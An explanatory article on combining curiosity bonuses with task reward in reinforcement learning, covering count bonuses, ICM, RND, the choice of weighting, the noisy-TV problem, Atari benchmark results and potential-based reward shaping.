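# Combining curiosity and task reward in reinforcement learning: fixed sums, changing weights and arbitrators

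## Task reward, curiosity reward and their sum

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total numerical reward. In a video game the reward may be the points on the screen, and for a robot arm it may depend on how close the gripper is to an object. Researchers call this kind of reward, which measures performance on the task the designers want done, extrinsic reward or task reward, written r_E here. Many agents also receive a second reward for exploring, which their own learning system computes, usually for novelty or surprise. This is the intrinsic reward, or bonus, written r_I. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces such rewards to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton in 1991. The two rewards can favor different actions, so an agent's designers have to decide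 how to combine them.

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when a person does something for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" describes only how a reward is computed, which is from the agent's own record of experience rather than from a fixed rule about the task. A motive can therefore be internal to the agent and still be extrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives hunger as an example.

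### The vocabulary, on a corridor of four cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D. It starts in A and at each time step moves left or right (moving left from A leaves it in A). Reaching D gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Every other move gives a reward of 0. The state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are left and right. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

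The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right from A collects 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "always go right", it is 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B and 1 in C. Under the coin-toss policy, the value of A is only about 0.43, because the agent wanders and takes longer to reach the reward. In practice, an agent does not know these values and has to estimate them from experience.

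An on-policy method such as Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. An off-policy method estimates the value of a different policy. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. When both methods are trained on the moves of the same coin-tossing agent, Sarsa's estimate for cell A settles at about 0.43 and Q-learning's at 0.81.

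### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

The coin-tossing agent needs twelve steps on average to reach D, and from then on it has a reward to learn from. Finding the reward can take far longer when every wrong move sends the agent back to the start. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) use a toy problem called the blind cliff walk, in which one of two actions takes the agent to the next of N states, the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start, and only the last state gives a reward. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to find the reward once, which is about a thousand steps for N = 10, a million for N = 20 and a billion for N = 30. A better learning rule doesn't help before the first success, because until then every action has received the same reward of zero.

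The standard real example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game in which the player collects keys, opens doors and avoids traps. To reach the key in the first room, the player must get down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of these five moves, so if each succeeded one time in ten, the player would reach the key one time in a hundred thousand. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate for random play at about one reward per half million steps. The whole first level has 24 rooms and four keys, and according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent has to collect three of the keys and visit at least 15 rooms to finish it.

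OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) concludes that in games like Montezuma's Revenge exploration is harder than learning, and gives good evidence for this. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough and started each training episode from a state near its end, moving the starting point earlier whenever at least 20 per cent of the attempts matched the human's score on the remaining stretch. The agent never had to search for long, and an ordinary learning algorithm, PPO, then reached 74,500 points against the human's 71,500. On the cliff walk the same method cut the training needed from exponential in N to quadratic. Some of the agent's skill was brittle. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, its average fell to 10,000, which was still far above what agents without a demonstration had managed.

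Demonstrations are often not to be had, though. A bonus for exploring is the alternative.

### Formulas for novelty and surprise

The oldest idea is to count. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the count bonus is

r_I(s) = 1/√n(s).

The first visit to s earns a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn about s. A bonus that shrinks faster can leave the agent exploring too little. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that, for this reason, bonuses no larger than a multiple of 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

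Counting doesn't work well when states are screen images, because almost no image recurs exactly. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns each image a probability ρ, and compared it with the probability ρ′ that the model would assign after seeing the image once more. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For a state that made up 1 of 10 observations, ρ is 1/10 and ρ′ is 2/11, so the formula gives 1, the true count. For an image that only resembles earlier ones, it gives a value between those for a new image and a repeated one. At that time, most published agents averaged close to zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to move reliably through 15 rooms.

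Surprise is a different quantity from rarity, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, pay for it directly. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has an encoder φ that turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, its features. A forward model takes the features of the current state s and the chosen action, and predicts the features of the next state s′. The bonus is the size of its error:

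r_I = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) the outcome and η a scaling factor. With two features and η = 1, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) against an outcome of (0.6, 0.2) pays 0.125; after more training, a prediction of (0.5, 0.3) pays 0.01. The encoder learns from a second network, the inverse model, which has to work out from φ(s) and φ(s′) which action the agent took. Features that do not help with that, such as leaves moving in a breeze, have no reason to survive in φ.

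Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built on the game *Doom*, where the only reward was +1 for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, the learning algorithm A3C succeeded in 0 per cent of runs alone and 100 per cent with the module. From 350 steps away, plain A3C never succeeded, while A3C with the module succeeded in 66 per cent of runs (presumably two, as each method had three runs). The team also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the goal, so the gain did not come simply from adding extra reward.

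Random network distillation (RND) drops the prediction of the future altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network g learns to reproduce f's output on the observations the agent meets, and the bonus is again the error:

r_I(s) = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖².

The method relies on g becoming good at imitating f's output on the kind of observation it has trained on and staying bad at it elsewhere; the output itself has no meaning. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained g mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of another digit, and found that g's error on new images of that digit fell as the digit's share of the training set grew.

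All these bonuses shrink with familiarity. In the count bonus the decline is written into the formula. With ICM and RND it comes from training, because the same experience that earns the agent its bonus also serves as a training example for the network whose error pays it. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) accordingly calls curiosity a consumable resource. (Where the world is random, a forward model's error may never run out, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.)

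When the curiosity reward runs out, an agent trained on it alone can get worse. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. Placed in the third level without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After further training there with the same reward, it covered only 98. The agent had got stuck at a hard spot. As the stretch before that spot became familiar, it had almost no reward left to learn from, and its policy deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

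### Adding the two rewards

Most curiosity methods train the agent on the mixed objective, the expected discounted sum of

r_E + λ·r_I,

where the weight λ sets how much the bonus counts against the task reward. At λ = 0 the agent ignores novelty, and as λ grows the task matters less and less. Notation varies. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the bonus a weight between 0 and 1 and the task reward the remainder. Only the ratio affects which policy is best, so a weight of 0.9 in their form is λ = 9 in this one.

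To see how the weight λ affects behaviour, suppose the corridor has a side room next to A that ends the episode and gives no task reward, only a count bonus of λ/√n on the n-th visit. Suppose also that the agent already knows the way to D and the corridor is so familiar that its own bonuses have vanished. Going right is then worth 0.81. With λ = 0.5, the side room's bonus is always too small to make entering worthwhile. With λ = 1, the first visit earns 1 and the second would earn about 0.71, so only one visit is worthwhile. With λ = 10, the agent does best to enter 152 times before it returns to the task. The break-even count is (λ/0.81)², so it grows with the square of λ.

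In this example, the agent's preference changes even though the weight is fixed, because the reward for the same move keeps falling. The value estimates have to keep adjusting to the falling reward. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that old bonuses persist in those estimates, so an agent that learns by averaging would keep visiting the side room for novelty it has already used up. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023) include a summary of the visit counts in the state they give the policy network. This makes the reward a fixed function of the network's input, and they report better results with several bonuses. Burda and colleagues keep separate value estimates for the two rewards.

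Theory offers little help in choosing λ, because the right value depends on the units of both rewards. Bellemare and colleagues settled on 0.05 after a coarse sweep. *TopoExplore* (2026), which runs RND and ICM as baselines on Atari games, also set the scale of the RND bonus to 0.05, after trying 0.05 and 0.5. These two values aren't comparable, because a pseudo-count and a network's error are on different scales. Pathak and colleagues use no separate weight and scale the curiosity reward through η instead. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of intrinsic returns, which at least keeps its size steady across games and over the course of training.

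Their results on *Montezuma's Revenge* almost amount to a comparison of the combined reward with each reward alone. PPO trained on task reward alone averaged 2,497 points at the end of training. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21, but their scores were erratic because they were no longer rewarded for picking up a key once doing so had become routine. With both rewards, the average was 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The combination clearly beat task reward alone, and it turned exploration into points more dependably than the bonus alone did.

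Other methods have since scored much higher. Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports over 35,000 points without domain knowledge. But the game is still hard for curiosity bonuses. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most intrinsic-reward methods fail to score at all, and a newer bonus based on learning progress needs 20 million steps to start making progress, compared with 50 million for RND.

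### The arbitrator

Task reward and curiosity reward can be added because, as Barto points out, the same learning algorithm works whether a reward is extrinsic or intrinsic. But a learner that receives only the sum cannot tell how much of it came from each, so another part of the design has to determine how much each reward counts.

That part is the arbitrator, which is whatever in an agent decides, by weighting or by selection, which reward or policy governs behaviour at a given time. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include a fixed λ, the simplest arbitrator, which the designers set once, before training, for every state and every stage of learning. A schedule is slightly more complex. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, gives the weight a time index so that it can decay during training. The most complex arbitrator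 is a learned selector, which might keep one policy for exploring and another for the task, give one of them control for a while based on how each has performed, and improve its choices with experience. With a fixed λ, the curiosity bonus may shrink as the environment becomes familiar, but the rate at which the agent trades novelty for task reward stays the same regardless of how the agent is doing.

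## Why a fixed sum of the two rewards is brittle

A fixed λ can cause four problems. The first is bias, because the policy that maximizes the sum may not maximize task reward. The second is scale, because the two rewards come in different units, so the same λ can have a slight effect in one task and an overwhelming one in another. The third is drift, because the bonus changes while the agent is still learning from it. The fourth is validity, because the bonus may reward something other than useful exploration. These problems are worth distinguishing because fixing one often does nothing for the others.

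### An exit and a loop

Suppose an agent is in a room with two possible actions. Taking the exit pays a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Taking the loop leads back to the same room and pays no task reward, only a bonus of 0.2. With γ = 0.9, looping for ever is worth

0.2λ + 0.9·0.2λ + 0.9²·0.2λ + … = 0.2λ/(1 − 0.9) = 2λ,

and leaving at once is worth 1. The agent therefore abandons the task once λ exceeds 0.5. At λ = 0.49 it leaves immediately and collects the whole task reward, and at λ = 0.51 it never leaves and collects none. Looking one step ahead gives the same threshold, because one more turn earns 0.2λ and costs 0.1 by delaying the exit.

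This agent has found the best policy for the sum, so a better learning algorithm would only find the loop more reliably. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a small grid world. The agent there earned +1 for every step it spent at a spot at the top of the map. A corridor at the bottom held colored dots that moved to new random places at the start of every episode, so the RND bonus for them never ran out. Over five runs, agents with the bonus did worse than agents trained on task reward alone.

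Burda and colleagues saw something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once their RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such dangerous states stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the agent keeps getting a bonus for visiting them.

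How much the bias matters depends on where the bonus leads. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, and one version still outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games they tried. In *Breakout*, for instance, hitting more bricks makes the remaining pattern harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. The researchers credit the people who design games, who are good at putting rewards where a curious player will look. In some games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones. (One special form of added reward, potential-based shaping, avoids the bias by construction.)

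### Whether fading bonuses solve the problem

If the bonus shrinks with familiarity, as real bonuses typically do, the agent gets back to the task by itself, but a large λ can delay this for thousands of visits. For example, if the loop's bonus is 0.2/√n on the n-th visit, another turn is worthwhile as long as 0.2λ/√n is more than 0.1, which holds until n reaches 4λ². That is 4 visits at λ = 1, 100 at λ = 5 and 10,000 at λ = 50. After that the agent takes the exit, and in later episodes it does so immediately.

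For this bonus, the reply is correct about where training ends up, but the delay can be very long. The delay grows with the square of λ, as it did for the side room off the corridor, and each loop has its own count, so the delays add up. In a room with a thousand such loops, an agent with λ = 5 would spend about 100,000 steps on them. If training stopped after 50,000 steps, the agent would never have turned to the task.

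Drift makes the delay longer because the agent's value estimates still include old bonuses. At λ = 5, an agent that values the loop at the average of all its past bonuses stays for about 370 turns instead of 100.

A bonus can also fade before the policy has learned how to reach a new place, because the network that computes the bonus is learning at the same time. Burda and colleagues ran more copies of *Montezuma's Revenge* in parallel to give the policy more experience per update, and slowed the bonus network's training so that the bonus declined at the same rate as before. Scores rose, and the average reached 10,070 with 1,024 copies.

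ICM has another source of drift because its features change during training as well as its predictions. Freezing the features at random values removes this source. But in the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, learned features still did better than random ones in 55 per cent of the Atari games, so stability was evidently not the only thing that mattered.

Some bonuses are not meant to fade over training. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has seen, from episodic ones, which reset every episode. Episodic bonuses work well in games that generate a new level each time. But if the count in the example reset every episode, an agent with λ = 5 would go round the loop about 100 times in every episode, however long it trained.

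### One weight, many scales

The threshold of 0.5 in the first version of the example holds only for those numbers. If the reward for exiting were 100 instead of 1, the threshold would be 50. If γ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, looping forever would be worth 20λ and the threshold would fall to 0.05. A designer facing a new task usually doesn't know how large its rewards or the bonus will be.

Even on a single task, the best weight can differ between bonuses by a factor of 1,000. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tuned the weights of four bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using the same learning algorithm for each. The best λ was 0.1 for pseudo-counts from the image model PixelCNN, 0.005 for ICM, 0.0005 for pseudo-counts from an older image model, CTS, and 0.0001 for RND. The two pseudo-count bonuses use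 the same formula, but their best weights still differ by a factor of 200. Bellemare and colleagues had chosen a weight 100 times the value that worked best here with CTS.

*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds the two rewards without a weight. This is equivalent to setting λ = 1 and assumes that they are on comparable scales.

The usual remedy is normalization. Burda and colleagues, for example, divide the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns. They also clip the game's own rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and weight the task reward twice as heavily as the bonus. Normalizing and clipping make a weight chosen on one game more likely to be reasonable on another.

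Clipping and normalization leave several problems. Clipping alters the task, since an item worth 1,000 points now counts no more than one worth 100. Dividing every bonus by the same number preserves their relative sizes, so a source of novelty that is useless for the task stays just as attractive compared with the others. The trade-off between bonus and task reward also remains. If the loop gives a bonus of 0.2 after normalization, the agent still abandons the exit at λ = 0.5. Normalization can also stop the bonus from fading. If the running estimate followed recent bonuses closely, the divisor would shrink along with the bonus, and the loop would go on giving the same normalized bonus. This effect is much weaker when the estimate covers the whole of training.

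The discount factor also acts as a weight. Burda and colleagues used separate discount factors for the two rewards. They found that raising the task reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but that also raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 made results worse.

Chen and colleagues also tried normalizing the task reward, dividing it by a running measure of its spread. These are average scores from six of their games:

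| Game | Task reward only | With RND | With RND and normalized task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 |
| *Time Pilot* | 19,545 | 9,181 | 21,409 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 |

Normalization recovered all the score lost to the bonus in *James Bond* and *Time Pilot*, which suggests that the problem there was mostly scale. It recovered very little in *Elevator Action*. In *Gopher*, where the bonus had more than doubled the score, normalization brought the score below its level without the bonus.

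### The record on Atari games

The bonus helps a lot in some of these six games and hurts a lot in others. Two research groups have tested bonuses across nearly all the standard Atari games, and both found that adding one doesn't improve performance on average.

Ali Taïga and colleagues added each of the four bonuses in turn to Rainbow, a strong variant of Q-learning, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. They mainly compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally moves at random. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the researchers had tuned the weights, the bonuses clearly helped, and one agent reached 5,000 points. On five of the six other games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. On easier games, they typically lowered the score.

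*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), the fuller version of the work, covered 60 games and found that gains on a few of them came with losses of about the same size on others. Because *Montezuma's Revenge* may have been the wrong game for choosing weights, the researchers also retuned the two most sensitive bonuses on five easier games. Scores rose on those five, but neither bonus did any better on easy games outside the tuning set. Extending training to a billion frames did not help on the hard games either. The test was a little unfair to RND, because it used the bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it.

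Chen and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, PPO, on 61 games, with at least five runs per method and game. They compared runs with RND to runs with task reward alone on the same game. Averaged over the games, the RND run scored higher 49 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half, with a 95 per cent interval from 46 to 52 per cent. On an unknown game, RND was therefore about as likely to do worse as to do better. The average hides the large differences in the table above. They list 30 of the 61 games as ones where RND did better.

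Of the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore, RND raised the average score on only two, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*, and lowered it on the other five, in some cases only slightly. The published scores therefore don't show RND winning on the hard games and losing on the easy ones. Short training may explain part of this. Burda and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps as Chen and colleagues did on most games, and in their results RND was well ahead on *Private Eye*, with 8,666 points against 105, and slightly ahead on *Gravitar*.

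Chen and colleagues tried five constant weights in each of six games, and no setting helped consistently. The weights ranged from one at which the bonus was far larger than the task reward to one at which it hardly counted. The weight λ that made the two rewards roughly equal was 5 in *Time Pilot* and *Venture*, 30 in *Yars' Revenge* and 388 in *Enduro*. Balancing the two rewards greatly improved RND in *James Bond* but harmed it in *Yars' Revenge*. A designer could not have guessed the right weight from the type of game, because *James Bond* counts as easy to explore, yet a fairly heavy bonus did better there than a very light one. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight during training and beat RND even when RND used these tuned weights.

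Curiosity bonuses can still help. In the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, agents trained on task reward alone never found the goal in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the end, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy TV

The Atari results measure whether a bonus raises the score, so they don't separate the four faults. Validity is easiest to examine separately when the world is random. Suppose that each turn of the loop shows the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and that the bonus is the squared error of the agent's prediction. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however much the agent practises. Looping for ever is then worth 2.5λ, so the agent never takes the exit once λ exceeds 0.4.

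This is called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent sits in front of a television showing static. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple, or training has failed to find the best model available. Only the first is a reason to explore, but the agent can't tell from the error alone which of the four caused it.

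*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models (2015)* gives an early example. In the game *Q\*bert*, the prediction model could not cope with a sudden change in the environment, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus, and the agent's score fell below its score without the bonus. Even a constant bonus matters in a game that ends, because it rewards the agent for every step it delays the end.

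In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a TV in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. The inverse model in ICM is supposed to discard whatever the agent's actions do not affect, but here the agent's actions did affect the TV.

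The problem also occurs when nobody has deliberately introduced it. The Atari games in the RND experiments sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so an agent at the boundary between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* could not predict which room it would be in after the next step. Agents with a forward-model bonus oscillated between the two rooms and averaged 400 points, far below the agents trained on task reward alone.

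RND partly avoids the difficulty because it predicts a fixed, deterministic function of the current image. But a screen that keeps showing new images still produces unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested RND agents on MountainCar, a simple driving task. They visited 45.5 per cent of the possible states in the ordinary version and 28.0 per cent when one action replaced the observation with random numbers.

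Another remedy is to reward learning progress, which means paying for the improvement in a prediction instead of its error. In the coin example the error was 0.25 before the latest round of training and is 0.25 after it, so the bonus is zero. The version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other learns how large the first network's errors were before its latest update. The bonus is

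r_I = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now).

The second network is there because individual errors are erratic, and the difference between two of them can be negative even when the model has learned something. The researchers prove, for a simplified model with independent Gaussian noise, that this bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing from the new data.

On MountainCar, agents with this learning-progress bonus covered 76.5 per cent of the states without noise and 67.0 per cent with it. Coverage fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent for ICM-style agents, and from 91.2 to 61.0 per cent for agents rewarded for disagreement within a group of models. With only five runs per method and a wide spread between them, the lead of 67.0 over 61.0 is weak evidence, but the collapse of the ICM-style agents is clear. Without noise, learning progress covered less than ICM,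 so protection against noise meant lower coverage when there was none. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still adds the bonus to task reward with a fixed weight, so the bias and the problem of scale remain.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, estimate the noise directly. They want to reward an agent for improving its predictions over everything it has seen so far, but computing this at every step would be far too slow. They show that when future rewards count almost as much as present ones, the total reduces to a sum, over all steps, of the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. A second network, the critic, estimates the remaining error. If a transition has an error of 0.6 now and the critic estimates that 0.1 will remain, the bonus is 0.5. For the coin toss, the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

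In this scheme, plain prediction error is the special case where the critic always outputs zero, and one-step learning progress is the case where the error just after an update is used in place of the final error. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to become accurate before the prediction model does, since judging how predictable something is should be easier than predicting it. In a partly random grid world, their agent learned a more accurate model of its surroundings than agents with error, count or RND bonuses, and learned it faster. The experiment did not measure success at a task.

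### Bonuses that reward the wrong experience

Even a bonus perfectly protected against noise may reward the wrong things. The last room on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points. They conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as finding out what an object does, but not long-term plans.

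The theoretical paper *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) describes a simple environment in which several standard bonuses favor the less informative of two choices. The environment contains an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, and each button press makes it show a digit that the agent controls and a random color. The agent already knows the rule that generates the digit and color. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

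Viteri and colleagues judge which choice explores better by asking whether the record from one could be used to reconstruct the record from the other. An agent that has inspected can produce a realistic record of play by copying what the alarm did and tossing coins for the colors. But playing alone doesn't give an agent enough information to reproduce the result of an inspection, because after any period of silence the alarm may still be about to ring. The smallest worst-case error in such a reconstruction is called the deficiency, and it equals (1 − s)/2 for an agent that inspects with probability s. It is 0 if the agent always inspects and 1/2, which is no better than guessing, if it never does.

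Under a count bonus like the one Bellemare and colleagues proposed, every optimal policy skips inspection when the scoring period is at least 64 steps, because the switched-off display keeps showing the same symbol while the active one varies. A bonus for surprise also favors play, because every new random color adds one bit, however long the agent plays, even though the agent knows the rule behind the colors. So does empowerment, which rewards the agent for how much its actions can influence its later observations. Since λ multiplies the whole bonus, increasing it gives this preference more weight, but no positive value changes which mode the bonus favors.

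Information gain, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the alarm, does better. It favors inspection whenever the scoring period is finite or the discount factor is below 1. But if the rewards continue forever without discounting, the preference disappears because silence is informative on average, and both modes yield 2 bits in total. Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, with each further step of delay half as likely as the one before, so the chance of a later ring is only 1 in 1,025 after ten silent ticks. In the worst case, though, the alarm is set for a later time than the agent has waited, and the agent has learned nothing from playing. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always ranks a strictly better explorer higher if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent considers each of them possible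 at the outset.

How the bonus measures learning also matters. Suppose the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. A bonus based on information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A bonus that sums the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities for the sixteen possible worlds gives 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second (1 for each bit), so it favors the option where the agent learns less.

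These results describe policies that maximize a bonus perfectly, and training may never reach them. An agent might also try inspection before learning that it yields less reward, and the data from that attempt would still be available for training. Viteri and colleagues designed the alarm example to show differences between the bonuses, and they give no estimate of how often real tasks resemble it. They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, but no algorithm can compute it in general. In an early benchmark, a version of the idea did not beat a standard reward for changes in belief on any test.

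## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The mixed objective is biased because some policies can collect more of the bonus than others. An added reward is policy-invariant if the optimal policies for the sum are exactly the optimal policies for the task alone. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the added reward's total the same whatever the agent does, and a theorem from 1999 gives a general method.

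### A reward that cancels itself

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains by moving to a state with a much higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

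[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent's choices can't affect it because s_0 is where the agent starts. Starting the sum from any later state s leaves −Φ(s). The value of every action in s therefore changes by the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

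In a chain of three states, A, B and C, the agent starts in A and moves left or right. Moving from B to C gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(C) = 0, the bonus is 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8 for moving from A to B, 0.9·1 − 2 = −1.1 for moving back from B to A, and 0.9·0 − 2 = −2 for moving from B to C.

| Route | Task return | Return with F added |
|---|---|---|
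| A, B, C | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| A, B, A, B, C | 0.729 | −0.271 |

Both returns fall by 1, the potential of A, so the direct route still has the higher return. If the agent instead received 0.8 for every move from A to B and no penalty for going back, moving back and forth for ever would earn about 4.2, against 1.7 for the direct route. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe a case from 1998 in which a bicycle-riding agent, rewarded for moving towards a goal, learned to ride in small circles.

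The added reward can change which policy is best if the final state's potential isn't zero. Suppose the episode stops after one move, before any task reward. Moving to B earns 0.8 and staying in A earns 0.9·1 − 1 = −0.1, so the added reward creates a preference where the task has none. The usual remedy is to count the final potential as zero wherever the episode stops, so that both moves earn −1.

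Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward without this form, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. The loop bonus in the earlier example did not change the best policy at λ = 0.49, but a designer would need to know the value of the exit to tell. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of harmless changes task by task.

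### Why curiosity bonuses fall outside the theorem

In the theorem, Φ depends only on the state, so the same move always earns the same F. A count bonus is 1 for the first visit to B and about 0.71 for the second, and no fixed values of Φ(A) and Φ(B) can produce both. The ICM and RND bonuses can also change for the same move, because they depend on networks that change during training. These bonuses are also never negative, so an agent that moves from A to B and back receives two bonuses and no penalty.

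Forbes and colleagues later loosened the requirement on Φ, letting the potential depend on anything, including everything the agent has done since training began. They require that the average of the leftover term at step t, γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t, not depend on the action the agent takes at that step. A potential that matches a given curiosity bonus still had to be found.

### Cancelling the bonus within the episode

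Almost any bonus already has the right form. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is F with the potential Φ_t = −U_t. Nobody has to know U_t in advance, because the agent receives only the difference. Only the condition at the end of the episode is not yet met.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the first method of Forbes and colleagues, meets that condition by adding the bonus as usual until the last step and then subtracting all of it. Suppose an episode has three steps, with bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two. With γ = 0.9, the penalty on the last step is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1.79. It is larger than the sum of the bonuses to make up for the discounting between each bonus and the last step. Discounted to the first step, the bonuses total 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 and the penalty is 0.81·1.79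 = 1.45, so they cancel. After the first step, the remaining bonus and penalty total 0.5 − 0.9·1.79 = −1.11. This total would still be −1.11 if the second step had no bonus, so the agent's choice at that step doesn't change it.

The proof assumes that episodes end and that the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's later actions. Count bonuses, ICM and RND satisfy the second condition, but most versions of empowerment do not, because their bonus for a state depends partly on what the agent will do there.

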